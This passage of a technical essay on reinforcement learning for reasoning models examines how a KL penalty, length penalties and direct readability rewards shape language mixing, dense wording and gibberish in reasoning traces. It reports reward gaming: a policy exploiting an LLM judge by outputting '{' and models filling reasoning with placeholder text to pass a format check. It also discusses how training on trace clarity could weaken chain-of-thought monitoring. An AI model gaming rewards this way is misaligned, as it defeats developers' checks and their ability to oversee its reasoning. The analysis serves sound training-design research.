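The formula for the optimal policy predicts how far the length penalty should shift the choice. If the short form saves Δ tokens, its log-odds against the long form rise by λΔ/β. Suppose the original model uses both forms equally often and the short one saves one token. The ideal policies would then use the short form this often:

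| Length penalty per token, λ | β = 0.04, reverse KL | β = 0.04, k3 in the loss | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Any share is equally good |
| 0.01 | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 68% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 84% | 100% |

The third column applies here because the experiment used k3 in the loss. That column comes from the forward-KL gradient that k3 gives, assuming that a single token determines which form the policy uses. With a KL penalty in either direction, the policy still uses both forms. With β at zero, the long form is never worth using, however small the length penalty.

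In the runs without a KL term, every length penalty above zero made the model almost always choose the short form. It left out "that" in more than 98% of cases in both of the constructions where the word was optional during training. With β at 0.04, the preference for short forms grew more gradually as the length penalty increased. People, by contrast, are more likely to include "that" before something unpredictable, where it helps the reader.

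The runs with neither penalty are the best evidence of what the KL term does by itself. The model's final use of the short form ranged from 0% to 100% across seeds. Both forms earned the same reward, so which one became dominant depended on chance, and there was no KL term to pull the policy back toward the reference model.

The preference for short forms also spread consistently to similar constructions that weren't part of the training, such as "so (that)" and "sure (that)". Of four less closely related constructions, only one shifted, and only without the KL term. The model became more likely to write "the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house". It didn't start choosing active sentences over passive ones, although that usually saved two tokens. One of the other constructions had little room to change, because the original model already preferred the short form.

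The experiment therefore supports the claim that a KL term limits drift in style, but only for a small model whose responses were each a single short sentence. Nobody assessed how hard the sentences were to read, and "knew the answer was wrong" is good English.

The length penalties were also far larger than a reasoning model could use. At 0.01 points per token, a 10,000-token response would lose 100 points. If such a response lost 0.1 points in total, the penalty would be 0.00001 points per token. With β at 0.001, this would raise the odds of choosing a form that saves one token by only 1%. In theory, a very small KL penalty is therefore enough to preserve ordinary grammar against such a length penalty. With no KL term, the policy would eventually drop every optional word. In practice, training may stop long before it reaches either result.

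### Other causes of hard-to-read text

A length penalty could plausibly cause dense wording, but it can't explain every readability problem. R1-Zero had no explicit length penalty and its responses grew longer during training, yet it still mixed languages.

The starting model seems more important for language mixing. DeepSeek blamed its bilingual base model, and the smaller models mixed languages more after fine-tuning alone. The participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* suspect that style passes from one generation of models to the next through fine-tuning too. According to one of them, Anthropic stopped rewarding the reasoning text directly with Claude 4.5, but still fine-tuned its newer models on traces from older ones. If so, the newer models' reasoning could be readable partly because of the earlier rewards. Comparing their text with another company's can't separate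 the effects of the KL term from those of inherited style.

Rewards that ignore the reasoning text are probably a cause of all three problems, because a reward can't keep the reasoning readable when the reasoning has so little effect on the result. Wang, Lange and colleagues found that models mixed languages in their reasoning but mostly answered in the language of the question. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, some Llama models and translation models filled the space for reasoning with placeholder text, which satisfied the format check. They also found that a Qwen model trained without explicit reasoning translated English to Chinese about as well as one trained with it, scoring 69.6 and 69.4 respectively.

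The role of a KL penalty is clearest for readability, because the penalty constrains aspects of the text that the reward ignores. Without it, the text can drift, but the starting model, the length penalty and chance determine where it goes. This also explains why many recipes without a KL term still produce readable reasoning.

### A KL penalty or a direct reward

Developers can also reward readability directly. We can compare the two approaches on language mixing using a 1,000-word English response that contains one continuous 50-word Chinese passage. As before, we assume the reference model gives the switch to Chinese a probability of one in 100,000, and we ignore the switch back to English.

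| Guard | Points lost | Gain in accuracy that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 0.012 | 1.2 percentage points |
| Reverse-KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.58 | 58 percentage points |
| DeepSeek's language reward | 0.05 | 5 percentage points |
| Mistral's bonus, if the classifier notices the passage | 0.1 | 11 percentage points |

DeepSeek's language reward depends on the amount of foreign text, so it would fall by 0.5 points if the passage grew to 500 words. The KL penalty would hardly change, because it depends on how many unlikely switches the policy makes. Mistral's classifier could miss a short passage because it gives the whole trace a single label. A KL coefficient of 0.05 would strongly discourage switching, but it would also penalize useful changes throughout a long response.

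A direct reward is therefore the better way to reduce language mixing. It takes little compute, and it works even if the reference model mixes languages. The reported loss of accuracy is small.

Gibberish and dense text are harder to penalize with a direct reward. DeepSeek's word count would give the maximum reward to a random string of English words. A language model could judge clarity instead, but policies can exploit such judges, as happened in the run that learned to output "{". Roytburg and colleagues found that the scores of open reward models diverged from the researchers' own measure of usefulness. A KL penalty doesn't require a definition of good writing, so it can discourage kinds of bad text that the developers didn't anticipate, provided the reference model assigns them low probability.

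Rewarding a reasoning trace directly for looking clear may also make it less informative to people who use it to monitor the model. A reward for staying in one language carries less of this risk than a general reward for sounding sensible, because it doesn't restrict the content. It is safer to measure clarity with human readers or Roytburg and colleagues' test, and to use the scores to compare checkpoints rather than to train the model.
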